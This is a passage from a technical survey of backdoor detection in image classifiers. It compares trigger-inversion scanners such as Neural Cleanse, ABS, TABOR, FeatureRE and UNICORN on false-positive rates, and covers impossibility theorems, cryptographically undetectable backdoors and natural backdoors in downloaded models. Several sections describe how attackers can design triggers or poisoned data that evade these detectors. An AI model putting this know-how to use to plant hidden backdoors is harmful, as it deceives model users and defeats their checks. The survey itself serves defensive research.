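The best recent counts to compare with the prediction come from Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They ran Neural Cleanse on 90 clean image classifiers after adding a little random noise to the weights. The predictions assume the usual threshold of 2.

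| Clean models | Labels | Predicted share flagged | Flagged | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 10 | 21% | 18 (30%) | 19% to 43% |
| 30 for traffic signs | 43 | 63% | 13 (43%) | 25% to 63% |

The prediction is roughly right for ten labels and probably too high for 43. The rate of flagged models also depends on more than the number of labels. All the traffic sign models have 43 labels, but Neural Cleanse flagged 1 of 10 small convolutional networks, 5 of 10 ResNet-18 networks and 7 of 10 vision transformers.

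The prediction fails for models with very large numbers of labels. Wang and colleagues scanned clean face recognisers with 1,283 and 2,622 labels, and both scored below 2. If the norms were normal and independent, the smaller model alone would have had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of scoring that low.

The average scores that Li and colleagues report for clean models show the same pattern. The third column below gives the average lowest score among N normal draws, assuming that their face task has the same 1,283 labels.

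| Task | Labels | Expected if normal | Mean index, normal range | Mean index, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Objects | 10 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Faces | 1,283 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The agreement is fair up to 43 labels and poor for faces. Under the normal assumption, the ten clean face models and ten clean traffic sign models alone would have produced about 16 flags, more than the 11 that NeuralCleanse++ raised across all 60 clean models.

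One reason for the failure is that a mask norm cannot be negative. Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that the norms are also distributed asymmetrically, and they rely on later work showing that the MAD is robust to this. But the lower bound still limits how high a small norm can score on the index. The maximum, for a norm of 0, is med(L) / (1.4826 · MAD). If the MAD is more than 34% of the median, this maximum is below 2, so the scanner cannot flag any label, even one with a planted trigger of a single faint pixel. If the norms followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the maximum would be 0.97. A long lower tail instead makes false alarms more common than the normal calculation suggests.

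Some newer detectors don't assume a normal distribution. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on the winning entries in a contest on trustworthy AI, describes one that gives each class a confidence score, fits an exponential distribution to all the scores except the highest, and flags the model if the highest score has a p-value below 0.08. That p-value is calculated as if the highest score were a single random draw. If the scores of ten classes were exponential, the highest score's p-value would fall below 0.08 in 57% of clean models, so 0.08 is not the detector's false positive rate.

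Another option is to set the threshold from the scores of known clean models, but this works only if the model under test resembles them. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), two clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate scored 5 to 6% above such a threshold.

### Searching pairs of classes

Searching each pair of source and target classes separately also widens the search. Each pair's norm is at most the norm for moving all classes into the same target, and the number of tests rises from N to N(N − 1). If scores were independent and normally distributed, a scanner with a threshold of 2 would flag 87% of clean ten-class models. It would flag practically every clean 43-class model, finding an average of 41 suspicious pairs in each.

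Pair scores are not independent, because a class that is easy to reach from one source is often easy to reach from others. If the nine scores for each target class in a ten-class model always moved together, the false-positive rate would fall to 21%. The true rate should lie between 21% and 87%.

Raising the threshold controls these false alarms, but a planted trigger then has to stand out more before the scanner reports it. Under the formula that Xiang, Xiong and Li proposed, holding the false positive rate at 5% requires a threshold of 3.25 instead of 2.57 for ten classes, and 4.03 instead of 3.04 for 43 classes.

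The pattern left by a backdoor that works from every source class partly makes up for this. In a ten-class model, such a backdoor lowers all nine norms for its target, whereas the natural confusion between cats and dogs mainly affects the pairs between those two classes. A trigger planted to work from a single source class produces only one small norm among 90, as a natural weakness between two classes would.

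### Limits on detection without assumptions

A search space is a set of assumptions about what a trigger can be. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, and it can perform poorly when several triggers share a target label. Widening the search relaxes such assumptions, and several theoretical papers study what a detector could achieve without any.

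In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, a defender who inspects a training set for poisoned examples cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a feature already in the data. They consider only this kind of defender, not one who scans a finished model, and they support the claim with examples rather than a proof. In one example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in the ImageNet training set and kept the correct labels. The trained classifier was then biased towards "cat" whenever a test picture contained a hat. In another, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make the classifier answer "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.

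What they do prove is that detection works under two assumptions. They define the strength of a feature as the change in the model's output, on examples with that feature, when the training set gains one more such example. They assume that the planted trigger is stronger, by a margin δ, than every other feature that occurs in equally many training examples. They also assume that a linear formula can predict the model's output from the list of examples it was trained on, with a mean squared error of at most ε. If n is the number of training examples, p the number of poisoned ones and C a constant, and if

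δ > 2·p·C·ε^(1/2)·n^(1/4),

then the poisoned examples are the only solution to a certain optimisation problem. Solving that problem exactly is impractical, so they use a greedy search. When they trained 100,000 models for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the strength assumption held for seven. It held for the eighth only after they trained the models on smaller random subsets of the data.

If a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, this method will identify the natural feature instead. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because the natural feature would then be the more effective trigger. But a user can't tell from this argument, or from Wang and colleagues' defence of their extra labels, whether a supplier tampered with the model.

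There is a real impossibility theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* by Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024). In their setting, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces a fraction γ of the N training examples. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones from a distribution P_b. The detector's risk is its probability of guessing the coin toss wrongly. They require the risk to be at most α for every pair of distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. (This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example.) If infinitely many different examples are possible, no detector can guarantee a risk below 1/2, which is what guessing achieves. If the number of possible examples is a finite number |X|, the guarantee requires

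N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √( (ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1)·ln(1/(2α)) )

For a risk of 10% and β = 0.001, that is at least 10^942 training examples for MNIST and 10^3697 for CIFAR-10. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only about ten. These bounds apply even to a detector that has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly, so someone with only the trained model and some clean images can do no better.

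The theorem concerns detection that works for every pair of clean data and attack, so it implies that each detector fails against some pair, not that it fails against common ones. Pichler and colleagues build such an attack for a detector that projects the data onto one direction and tests whether the projected values look normal. An attacker who knows the direction can shift the poisoned points so that their projections keep the expected distribution. With 150 examples, half of them poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and missed the attack. The theorem also doesn't predict a high false positive rate, because a detector that never raises an alarm also has a risk of 1/2.

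The bound disappears when β = 0, that is, when clean and poisoned examples never coincide. The watermark with pixel values of ±2000 is such a case. Anyone with the training set could find the stamped images immediately, but a buyer who receives only the model can't check for them this way.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection from the training set is possible when N is large enough for

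α > 2|X| · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

This condition is hard to meet. With only 100 possible examples, a tenth of the data poisoned, and the same α and β as before, it requires about 3.8 million training examples. The paper also criticises the way almost all published defences are evaluated, which is only on backdoored models, without a false positive rate for clean ones.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

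Cryptography sets a different kind of limit, on what a detector can compute. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues began this work in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, they define two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one using queries alone. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even when the algorithm also has all the weights and the training data. The 2022 paper uses digital signatures to achieve the black-box level for any class of models. It proves the white-box level for networks with a single layer of random features, assuming that the continuous learning with errors problem is hard.

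In their backdoor, the holder of a secret key computes a small change for each input, rather than using a single pattern that works on every image. For an input with d coordinates, they put the size of this change at roughly d^ε for some small ε, compared with √d for adversarial examples that arise naturally. Ignoring constants, for a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the planted change would have a size of about 2, compared with 55 for a natural one. The basic premise of Neural Cleanse would then be true, since the planted change is far smaller than any natural one, but the detector would still fail because it could not find the change.

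Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) qualify this in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, pointing out that in the construction based on continuous learning with errors, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key gives its holder. Their own theorem covers deep networks under three conditions: the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m values, the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range. The backdoored and honest models then differ in total variation distance by roughly √(m/n) at most, ignoring logarithmic factors, so even unlimited computing power gives a detector little advantage. This backdoor yields pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output. It doesn't force a particular label, so trigger inversion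 would not search for it.

Other successors apply these ideas to networks used in practice. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the signature-based construction to image classification. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) hides a backdoor in the weights of modern classifiers but does not prove full white-box undetectability. Such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed.

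Choudhary and colleagues avoid that obstacle by choosing their own clean models. They start from a trained classifier that ends in fully connected layers and make two versions of it. They add random noise to those layers in one version, and the same kind of noise plus a hidden backdoor in the other. They prove that distinguishing the two is at least as hard as Sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether random data vary slightly more along one unknown direction with few non-zero coordinates. The proof assumes that this problem is hard, that the classifier decides almost all inputs by a clear margin, and that the noise is too weak to overcome the margin. Under these assumptions, an efficient detector that flags the backdoored version must flag the clean version about as often.

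Of these theorems, this one comes closest to predicting false positives, but it has two weaknesses. First, the guarantee is asymptotic. The detector's advantage vanishes as the layers grow wider, but no rate is stated, so the theorem gives no firm bound for a network of a particular size. Second, ordinary training does not produce the noisy comparison models, so a scanner could flag every model with such noise in its weights and still pass all ordinary clean models. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector must judge a model by its behaviour, and so must give the same verdict on two models that classify every input alike. In their experiments, the noisy and original models agreed on 97.2% to nearly 100% of inputs.

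Neural Cleanse did no better than the theorem allows, flagging 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean ones. Choudhary and colleagues report an average advantage of 0.14, but this figure ignores whether the backdoored or the clean models were flagged more often. With ten models of each kind per setting, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.17.

Some of Choudhary and colleagues' triggers also worked on the original classifiers, before anyone altered the weights. For vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the trigger sent 18.6% of images to the target class on average, with a standard deviation of 35.5 points across ten models. These figures imply that it worked on roughly 80% of images or more in at least one model. They attribute such results to the natural rate at which altered images are classified as the target class, but a trigger that works this well on a normally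 trained model is a natural backdoor.

Even when a search can succeed, the number of queries it needs may depend on details that are hard to know in advance. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, consider a scanner that tries candidate triggers and gets back only the predicted labels. They construct two families of possible models, each with as many candidate triggers as models. Every trigger has the same success rate in both families, and the answers to each query have the same overall distribution. With 48 possible models, the best strategy needs at most 5 queries in one family and 15 in the other, and the gap widens as the families grow. If each query reveals only whether the target label came up, the scanner may need 47 queries in either family. Neural Cleanse has access to the weights and can follow gradients, so these counts don't apply to it directly.

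## Experiments with planted triggers of many sizes, shapes and kinds

Researchers who train both the backdoored and the clean models themselves know which detections are correct and which are false. They can plant triggers that are harder to find, widen the search to catch them, and count how many clean models the wider search flags.

### Trigger size

Wang and colleagues found Neural Cleanse's limit of 14 × 14 pixels on traffic signs by enlarging the planted trigger but not the search space, and they saw no additional false alarms as the trigger grew. They attribute the limit to the masks of the labels nobody attacked, which they say are larger in models with more labels, so a large planted trigger still stands out against them. This fits their finding that the limit is higher for faces (1,283 labels) than for digits (10), although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

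The trigger's appearance mattered much less. Neural Cleanse detected squares of randomly coloured pixels in all four tasks, as well as triangles and checkerboards on traffic signs. The number of triggers did matter, because the outlier test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign labels had their own trigger. The search still found the triggers, and every attacked label had a smaller mask than every unattacked one, but too many masks were small for the test to reliably flag them as outliers.

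A scanner can avoid this problem by setting an absolute size limit and reporting any trigger that works within it. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) first narrows the search by examining how neurons behave to identify which labels could be targets. It then optimises a small patch that makes the network classify all the available images of one class as the suspected target. With this kind of rule, raising the limit can only add alarms, provided the optimiser finds a working trigger whenever one exists, because a trigger that fits within 400 pixels also fits within 3,200.

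Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Ex-Ray*, measured how many false positives result from raising the limit on trigger size. They ran ABS on 552 clean models and 276 models with a planted polygon trigger, all from round 2 of the TrojAI competition, which classify synthetic traffic signs pasted onto photographs. The polygons covered 85 to 3,200 pixels, roughly the areas of a 9 × 9 square and a 57 × 57 square. The number of false positives grew substantially as the size limit rose from 400 to 3,200 pixels, and ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models at the highest limit. At a limit of 900 pixels, it found 254 of the 276 backdoored models (92%) and flagged 218 clean ones (39%).

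With a limit of 900 pixels, ABS missed 22 backdoored models. Raising the limit to 3,200 pixels would add more than 180 false alarms, which is at least eight for each extra backdoored model found, even if it caught all 22. A third of these 828 models were backdoored, so 54% of the alarms at 900 pixels were correct. If only 1% of the models in circulation were backdoored, about 2% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false alarm rates.

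False positives depend on more than the trigger size limit. In round 4, the organisers supplied only 2 to 5 clean images, down from 10 to 20 in earlier rounds, and ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean models at a limit of 1,200 pixels. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images, since a patch that makes the model misclassify every image is easier to find when there are fewer of them.

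Some false alarms would remain even under a strict size limit, because some of the signs differ only in a small symbol. In one clean model, two classes were both blue octagons, and ABS turned one into the other with a patch that resembled the symbol at the centre of the target sign. The patch was about as small as a planted trigger, so the two could not be distinguished by size. Neural Cleanse also flagged this model.

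Liu and colleagues point out that covering 80% of any picture with a picture from another class will very likely make a model predict that class. A search that allows large enough triggers should therefore find one in almost every competent classifier. But detecting some attacks requires allowing very large triggers. In a composite attack on a face recogniser, for example, the trigger is the presence of two particular people in the same picture, even if they look different from how they looked in training. Neither ABS nor Neural Cleanse can detect this attack, because the size limits needed to find it produce too many false positives.

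### Shape and position

Liu and colleagues keep the wide search and filter its results afterwards. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, instead make the search narrower. They began by running trigger inversion on one clean and one backdoored traffic sign classifier and sorting the wrong solutions. Some were scattered over the image and some were overly large. Others were compact but blocked the sign itself. A fourth kind overlaid the real trigger but included extra pixels. (The formula they give for this search has no penalty on mask size, unlike the one in Neural Cleanse, so it is unsurprising that some solutions were very large.)

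TABOR adds a penalty for each kind of wrong solution to the loss that the optimiser minimises:

| Wrong solution | Quantity the penalty adds to the loss |
|---|---|
| Overly large | The L1 and L2 norms of the mask, and of any pattern colour outside it |
| Scattered | The squared differences between neighbouring values, for the same two arrays |
| Blocking the object | The model's error on the true class after the masked pixels are blanked out |
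| Overlaying the real trigger | The model's error on the target label when it receives the trigger alone |

For a mask of ones and zeros, the second penalty equals the number of edges where a one meets a zero. A solid 4 × 4 square of ones in the middle of an otherwise empty mask has a penalty of 16. Sixteen isolated pixels have four such edges each, for a penalty of 64. Moving the square into a corner of the image reduces its penalty to 8, because two of its sides then have no neighbouring pixels.

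Guo and colleagues also replace the mask norm in the outlier test with a score that is the logarithm of a fraction. The numerator measures the trigger's size and scatter, and the denominator combines three success rates: how often the trigger produces the target label, how often the model predicts the true class once the trigger is cropped out, and how often the trigger's important pixels alone produce the target label. A label is suspicious when its score is unusually low.

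They compared TABOR with Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored models for traffic signs and 20 for a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The triggers were plain squares or Firefox logos in the corners of the image, in five sizes per dataset. To measure how well a recovered mask matched the planted trigger, they used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The averages work out as follows (counting no overlap as 0, and reading one misprinted score of 0.616 as 0.062, which is what its components give):

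| Planted triggers | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, squares | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Traffic signs, logos | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, squares | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, logos | 0.09 | 0.21 |

TABOR recovered triggers better in all four groups and did best on solid squares, the shape its penalties favour most. Guo and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor and flagged a clean model as backdoored, while TABOR correctly determined in every setting whether a model had a backdoor. However, TABOR typically also flagged classes that nobody had attacked. Guo and colleagues consider this harmless because patching the extra classes does not reduce accuracy.

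There is very little evidence on clean models, because the experiments tested only one per dataset, two in total. Neither was flagged as backdoored, but that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate as high as 78%.

TABOR's gains also depend on an assumption about the attacker. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of an image, because a trigger in the middle might hide the object and change how a person would judge the image. That reasoning is sensible for a sticker on a road sign, but it doesn't apply to a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which hides nothing. An attacker who has read the paper can choose such a pattern. The penalties also don't rule out natural backdoors whose triggers are compact and sit beside the object.

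### Kind of transformation

By 2022, attackers had triggers that no mask could describe well. WaNet warps the whole image slightly. Other attacks apply an Instagram filter, reduce the number of colour levels (BppAttack), or generate a different pattern for every image (the input-aware dynamic attack). A penalty that favours small masks is of little use against a trigger that changes nearly every pixel.

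FeatureRE, which Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, presented in 2022, looks for regularity inside the network instead. It splits the classifier after its last convolutional layer into a part A, which turns an image into a list of internal features, and a part B, which turns features into a label. A trigger that works on every picture should set some of these features to nearly the same values whatever the picture shows. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network F to transform images, while it searches for a mask m over the features. If t is the average of the masked features over the transformed images, the optimiser looks for F and m such that

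B((1 − m)·a + m·t) = target label

for the features a of any clean image. Three limits replace the penalty on mask size in pixels. The transformed image must stay close to the original, the masked features must vary little between transformed images, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the recovered features produce the target label more than 80% of the time, without comparing one label with another.

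In their own tests on CIFAR-10, FeatureRE flagged 1 of 20 clean models and found between 18 and 20 of the 20 backdoored models for each of four attacks. They also varied the three limits one at a time, using the input-aware attack, which gives a direct view of what widening the search does:

| Limit varied | Strict | Default | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the image | 0 false alarms, 2 misses | 1 false alarm, 1 miss | 3 false alarms, 0 misses |
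| Variation of the masked features | 1 false alarm, 3 misses | 1 false alarm, 1 miss | 2 false alarms, 1 miss |
| Share of features in the mask | 0 false alarms, 3 misses | 1 false alarm, 1 miss | 2 false alarms, 1 miss |

Each entry covers only 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, so no single row is strong evidence. Even a rise from 0 to 3 false alarms could easily be chance (p = 0.23). But loosening any of the three limits produced more false alarms and fewer misses, which agrees with the much larger ABS experiment.

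An attacker can also exploit these limits. Wang, Mei and colleagues deliberately trained backdoored models so that the trigger features depended on the rest of the image, and FeatureRE's accuracy dropped to 65%, from 98% on ordinary patch triggers. The attack also reduced the models' accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%.

The same group went further in 2023. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, let the optimiser learn the space in which the trigger is a simple overwrite. If φ converts an image into some other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back, the triggered image is

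x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

If φ(x) = x, this is the stamping formula of Neural Cleanse. If φ instead splits an image into waves of different frequencies, a tiny mask that overwrites a single frequency changes every pixel. UNICORN approximates φ and φ⁻¹ with two neural networks and trains them along with the mask and the pattern.

UNICORN still limits the mask, to 10% of the new space, but this alone rules out little because the optimiser chooses that space. Two other constraints do most of the restricting. The triggered image must look like the original, with a structural similarity score above 0.85, where 1 means identical. A small group of internal features must also determine the label regardless of the other features, which UNICORN tests by combining the group with features from different pictures. Without this second constraint, the recovered triggers worked on 65% of unseen images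 on average instead of 94%.

In the UNICORN paper's tests, UNICORN and Neural Cleanse each flagged 1 of 20 clean models, but UNICORN detected all 20 models with filter triggers, while Neural Cleanse detected 2. UNICORN's much larger search space did not increase false positives in these tests.

### Later comparisons

An outside test contradicts that result. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, ran the older methods on CIFAR-10 models with three architectures, using 20 clean models and 20 for each of five attacks per architecture. Two of the attacks use a fixed pattern, either a patch or a translucent image blended over the whole picture. The other three are WaNet, BppAttack and the input-aware attack. Summed over the architectures, the methods flagged:

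| Method | Backdoored, fixed patterns (120) | Backdoored, other triggers (180) | Clean (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 115 | 43 | 0 |
| TABOR | 115 | 38 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 94 | 117 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 104 | 139 | 20 |

UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), compared with 1 in 20 in its own paper. A gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

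The wider searches found many more of the warped, quantised and input-specific triggers, but fewer fixed patterns than Neural Cleanse. Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer methods are built to pick out strong internal features, while a simple patch leaves only weak ones. Their tests of BTI-DBF, a 2024 method that separates harmless from suspicious features, support this. BTI-DBF does not limit the size of its feature mask, which grew until it covered nearly everything, and the method found only 5 of 20 models with patch triggers and none of 20 with blended ones. When Xu and colleagues narrowed the search by penalising the mask's size, BTI-DBF found 18 of the patch models and all 20 of the blended ones, and still flagged none of the 20 clean models with that architecture. However, it flagged 9 of the 40 clean models with the other two architectures.

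Neural Cleanse also detected 59 of the 60 models with a blended trigger, even though that trigger is a faint picture covering the whole image. Models trained with it apparently also respond to a more compact pattern, and finding that pattern is enough to detect the backdoor.

Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms here, but that result should not be taken as typical. Choudhary and colleagues saw it flag 18 of 60 clean ten-class models, and chance alone should produce about 13. Xu and colleagues must have run a stricter version to flag none, or used models that were unusually even across classes. TABOR's results also vary, with no false alarms in 60 models here but 3 in 20 in both the FeatureRE and UNICORN papers. The settings and the choice of clean models evidently affect the false positive rate at least as much as the search space does.

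Detectors also tend to do better when their inventors run the tests. BAN, which Xu and colleagues propose, perturbs a model's weights and checks whether the resulting errors fall mostly in one class. In their tests, it flagged none of the 60 clean models and 290 of the 300 backdoored ones. FeatureRE and UNICORN also looked nearly perfect when their inventors tested them.

Recent work has introduced other detectors, but the problem remains. *DeBackdoor* (2025) still uses ABS and Neural Cleanse as baselines and outperforms them in most settings. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) traces false positives to classes with strong or unusual natural features. Such a class can score as high in a clean model as a real target class does in a backdoored one. The paper's method suppresses a class's natural features while computing the score, so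 that mainly the trigger's contribution remains.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a system that detects and then repairs backdoors. The system falsely flagged 12 clean models, about a quarter of those tested, a rate between those that Xu and colleagues measured for FeatureRE and UNICORN. Repairing those 12 models lowered their accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points and at most 4.7, whereas two older repair methods lowered the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 points on average. A false alarm therefore does fairly little harm if the user only wants to repair the model, but a mild repair doesn't help a supplier wrongly accused of tampering.

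The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which came out after the 2024 comparison, still calls UNICORN a robust solution and cites an average success rate of 95.6%. That figure measures how well the recovered triggers work in backdoored models and doesn't cover clean ones.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Tests with planted triggers can also overstate how many of those triggers a scanner finds. Xu and colleagues count a backdoored model as detected if the method flags it, but a natural backdoor in the same model may have caused the flag. On DenseNet-121, UNICORN flagged 8 of 20 models with a BppAttack trigger and 8 of 20 clean models, so there is no sign that it detected the planted trigger. If natural backdoors cause flags as often in backdoored models as in clean ones, UNICORN's overall detection rate of 81% would mean it found roughly 70% of the planted triggers.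 Checking whether the label the scanner identifies is the planted trigger's target, as Guo and colleagues did for TABOR, would remove most of these accidental detections.

Every alarm on a clean model counts as an error, even if the recovered trigger works reliably on new images. The false positive rate therefore includes both natural backdoors and failures of the optimiser, such as a patch that fools the model only on the few images used in the search. None of these experiments separates the two for the clean models it flags.

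Some planted triggers are natural features. *DeBackdoor* includes an attack in which a model misclassifies a ram only when it stands in a green meadow. Meadows are common in photographs, and a model could learn a similar association from unbalanced data without any attacker. A search wide enough to find the planted association would also find the accidental one.

A detection rate also applies only to the attacks tested. The six backdoors that Neural Cleanse found in its original 2019 test all used a fixed pattern in a fixed place. Five years later, Xu and colleagues ran it on 60 models with input-specific triggers, a kind first published in 2020, and it flagged none of them.

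## Natural backdoors in ordinary downloaded models

Researchers trained the clean models in those experiments for testing detectors. Natural backdoors also occur in image classifiers that anyone can download, including those distributed with PyTorch, a widely used software library. Studies of such models show what the triggers consist of and raise the question of whether a scanner that reports such a trigger has made a mistake.

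### Why a natural feature can act as a trigger

To recognize a junco, a small grey bird, a classifier only needs features that distinguish juncos from its other classes, not a complete description of the bird. Liu and colleagues show that, as a result, pasting a certain 25 × 25 pixel patch into the top left corner of hummingbird pictures causes a clean ImageNet classifier they downloaded to label 78% of them as juncos. When enlarged, the patch looks like a junco's eye and beak.

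The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the patch can change the answer without hiding the hummingbird. Suppose a picture scores 12 for hummingbird, 9 for junco and 1 for lorry. The junco score is already high because the two birds share most of their features. A patch that adds 4 points to the junco score changes the answer, but the lorry score would need more than 11 extra points. The more similar two classes are, the smaller the trigger needed to turn one into the other. The two blue octagons in the clean TrojAI model #123, mentioned earlier, are an extreme case, since a copy of the other sign's symbol is enough.

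Trigger inversion can find such features even when no trigger was planted for the class. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) show a trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered for the unattacked "airplane" class of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The trigger resembles an airplane and makes the classifier predict "airplane" almost every time. They add that such patterns can also hide a real attack, because the optimiser may converge on one of them instead of the planted trigger.

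Some natural triggers, however, have no recognizable features. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared triggers from two CIFAR-10 classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles). The transformer's trigger showed features of the target class and worked on 80.4% of images for the transformer and 72.4% for the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's trigger consisted of random-looking pixels, and such triggers rarely worked on the transformer. Resemblance to the target class therefore explains some natural triggers, while others rely on patterns that only certain networks respond to.

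### A definition that ignores who made the backdoor

The same group had already surveyed a large set of downloaded models in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which defines a backdoor vulnerability by four properties. The model must classify ordinary inputs accurately (functionality) and assign the target label to inputs with the trigger (exploitability). The same transformation must work on most inputs (uniformity), and a person must still classify the triggered input as before (human perception stability).

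If f is the model, g the trigger, t the target label, ℓ the classification loss and f_h an imaginary function that classifies as a person would, the conditions are

average of ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ η

average of ℓ(f(g(x)), t) ≤ τ

average of ℓ(f_h(g(x)), f_h(x)) ≤ γ

for small values of η, τ and γ. The second condition covers both exploitability and uniformity, because a single g has to succeed on average over all the inputs under attack. None of the conditions mentions poisoned data or an attacker, so planted and natural backdoors satisfy the definition equally.

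Nobody can compute f_h, so Tao and colleagues replace the third condition with a limit on the size of the change:

Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

Here h converts an image into a representation and Φ measures the distance between two representations. For a patch, h leaves the image unchanged and Φ counts the changed pixels. For a photo filter, h extracts averages and standard deviations that describe the image's style.

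A change that is small in this sense can still change a person's answer. If a patch for model #123 exactly covers the old symbol with the new one, the picture now shows a sign of the other class, and the classifier is right to change its answer. The patch would still count as a backdoor under the limit on changed pixels.

### The survey of 56 models

Tao and colleagues collected 20 types of planted backdoor from earlier papers, 11 of them for images, and looked for natural counterparts. They sorted the image backdoors into four classes by what the limit β applies to: the number of changed pixels, the overall change in pixel values, the largest change to any pixel, or the change in internal features. For text, they distinguished triggers that alter characters, words or sentence structure.

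Their search for image triggers resembles Neural Cleanse but treats size differently. It minimises

ℓ(f(g(x)), t) + λ·k·(Φ/β)^b

where k and λ are weights and b is greater than 1. With b = 4, for example, a trigger at half the limit incurs a penalty of k/16 and one at twice the limit a penalty of 16k. The optimiser can use almost any trigger below the limit at little cost, whereas Neural Cleanse keeps trying to shrink the mask. No comparison between labels follows. A trigger counts as a natural backdoor if it works well and is no larger than the planted triggers of the same type.

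The survey covers 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and 2 models that analyse computer programs. Tao and colleagues chose 20 of the image classifiers at random from the 36 ImageNet models on PyTorch's website and the other 20 from 32 CIFAR-10 models in two public repositories. For each they tried five or six random target labels and three to five random pairs of classes. Most searches used 100 images for CIFAR-10 or 300 for ImageNet, but Tao and colleagues measured success on the whole test set, which rules out patches that fool a model only on the images used in the search.

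They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The results for the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers vary widely by trigger type. Here each trigger has to work on images of all classes, and the last column counts the models in which it succeeded on at least 80% of the images.

| What the trigger does | What the limit applies to | Average success | Models at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
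| Overwrites a fixed patch | Number of changed pixels | 88% | 17 |
| Overwrites a patch that varies with the image | Number of changed pixels | 84% | 13 |
| Changes scattered pixels that vary with the image | Number of changed pixels | 58% | 1 |
| Replaces half the image with half of another | Number of changed pixels | 100% | 20 |
| Warps the image slightly (WaNet) | Overall pixel change | 32% | 0 |
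| Adds faint noise that encodes a string | Overall pixel change | 96% | 19 |
| Blends in a faint picture or pattern | Largest pixel change | 86% | 14 |
| Adds a reflection | Largest pixel change | 80% | 11 |
| Adds faint stripes | Largest pixel change | 69% | 3 |
| Applies a photo filter | Feature change | 68% | 3 |
| Gives the image a sunrise style | Feature change | 90% | 17 |

Each success rate is the best among the target labels tried, so a typical label would do worse. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score for replacing half the image is unsurprising. A picture that is half cat and half airplane contains plenty of genuine evidence for "airplane", and probably not everyone would still call it a cat.

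Warping is the exception, since no model had a warp trigger that worked on even half of the images. Tao and colleagues attribute this to such distortions not happening in the real world. A wider search therefore exposes many natural triggers in clean models if it allows changes of style, but hardly any if it only adds slight warps.

Tao and colleagues also tried a transformation that no planted attack on their list used, overwriting some of the frequencies that make up an image instead of its pixels. Within a small limit, the triggers this produced in the 20 CIFAR-10 models succeeded on 89.4% of images on average. The resulting pattern looks like raindrops or ripples on water.

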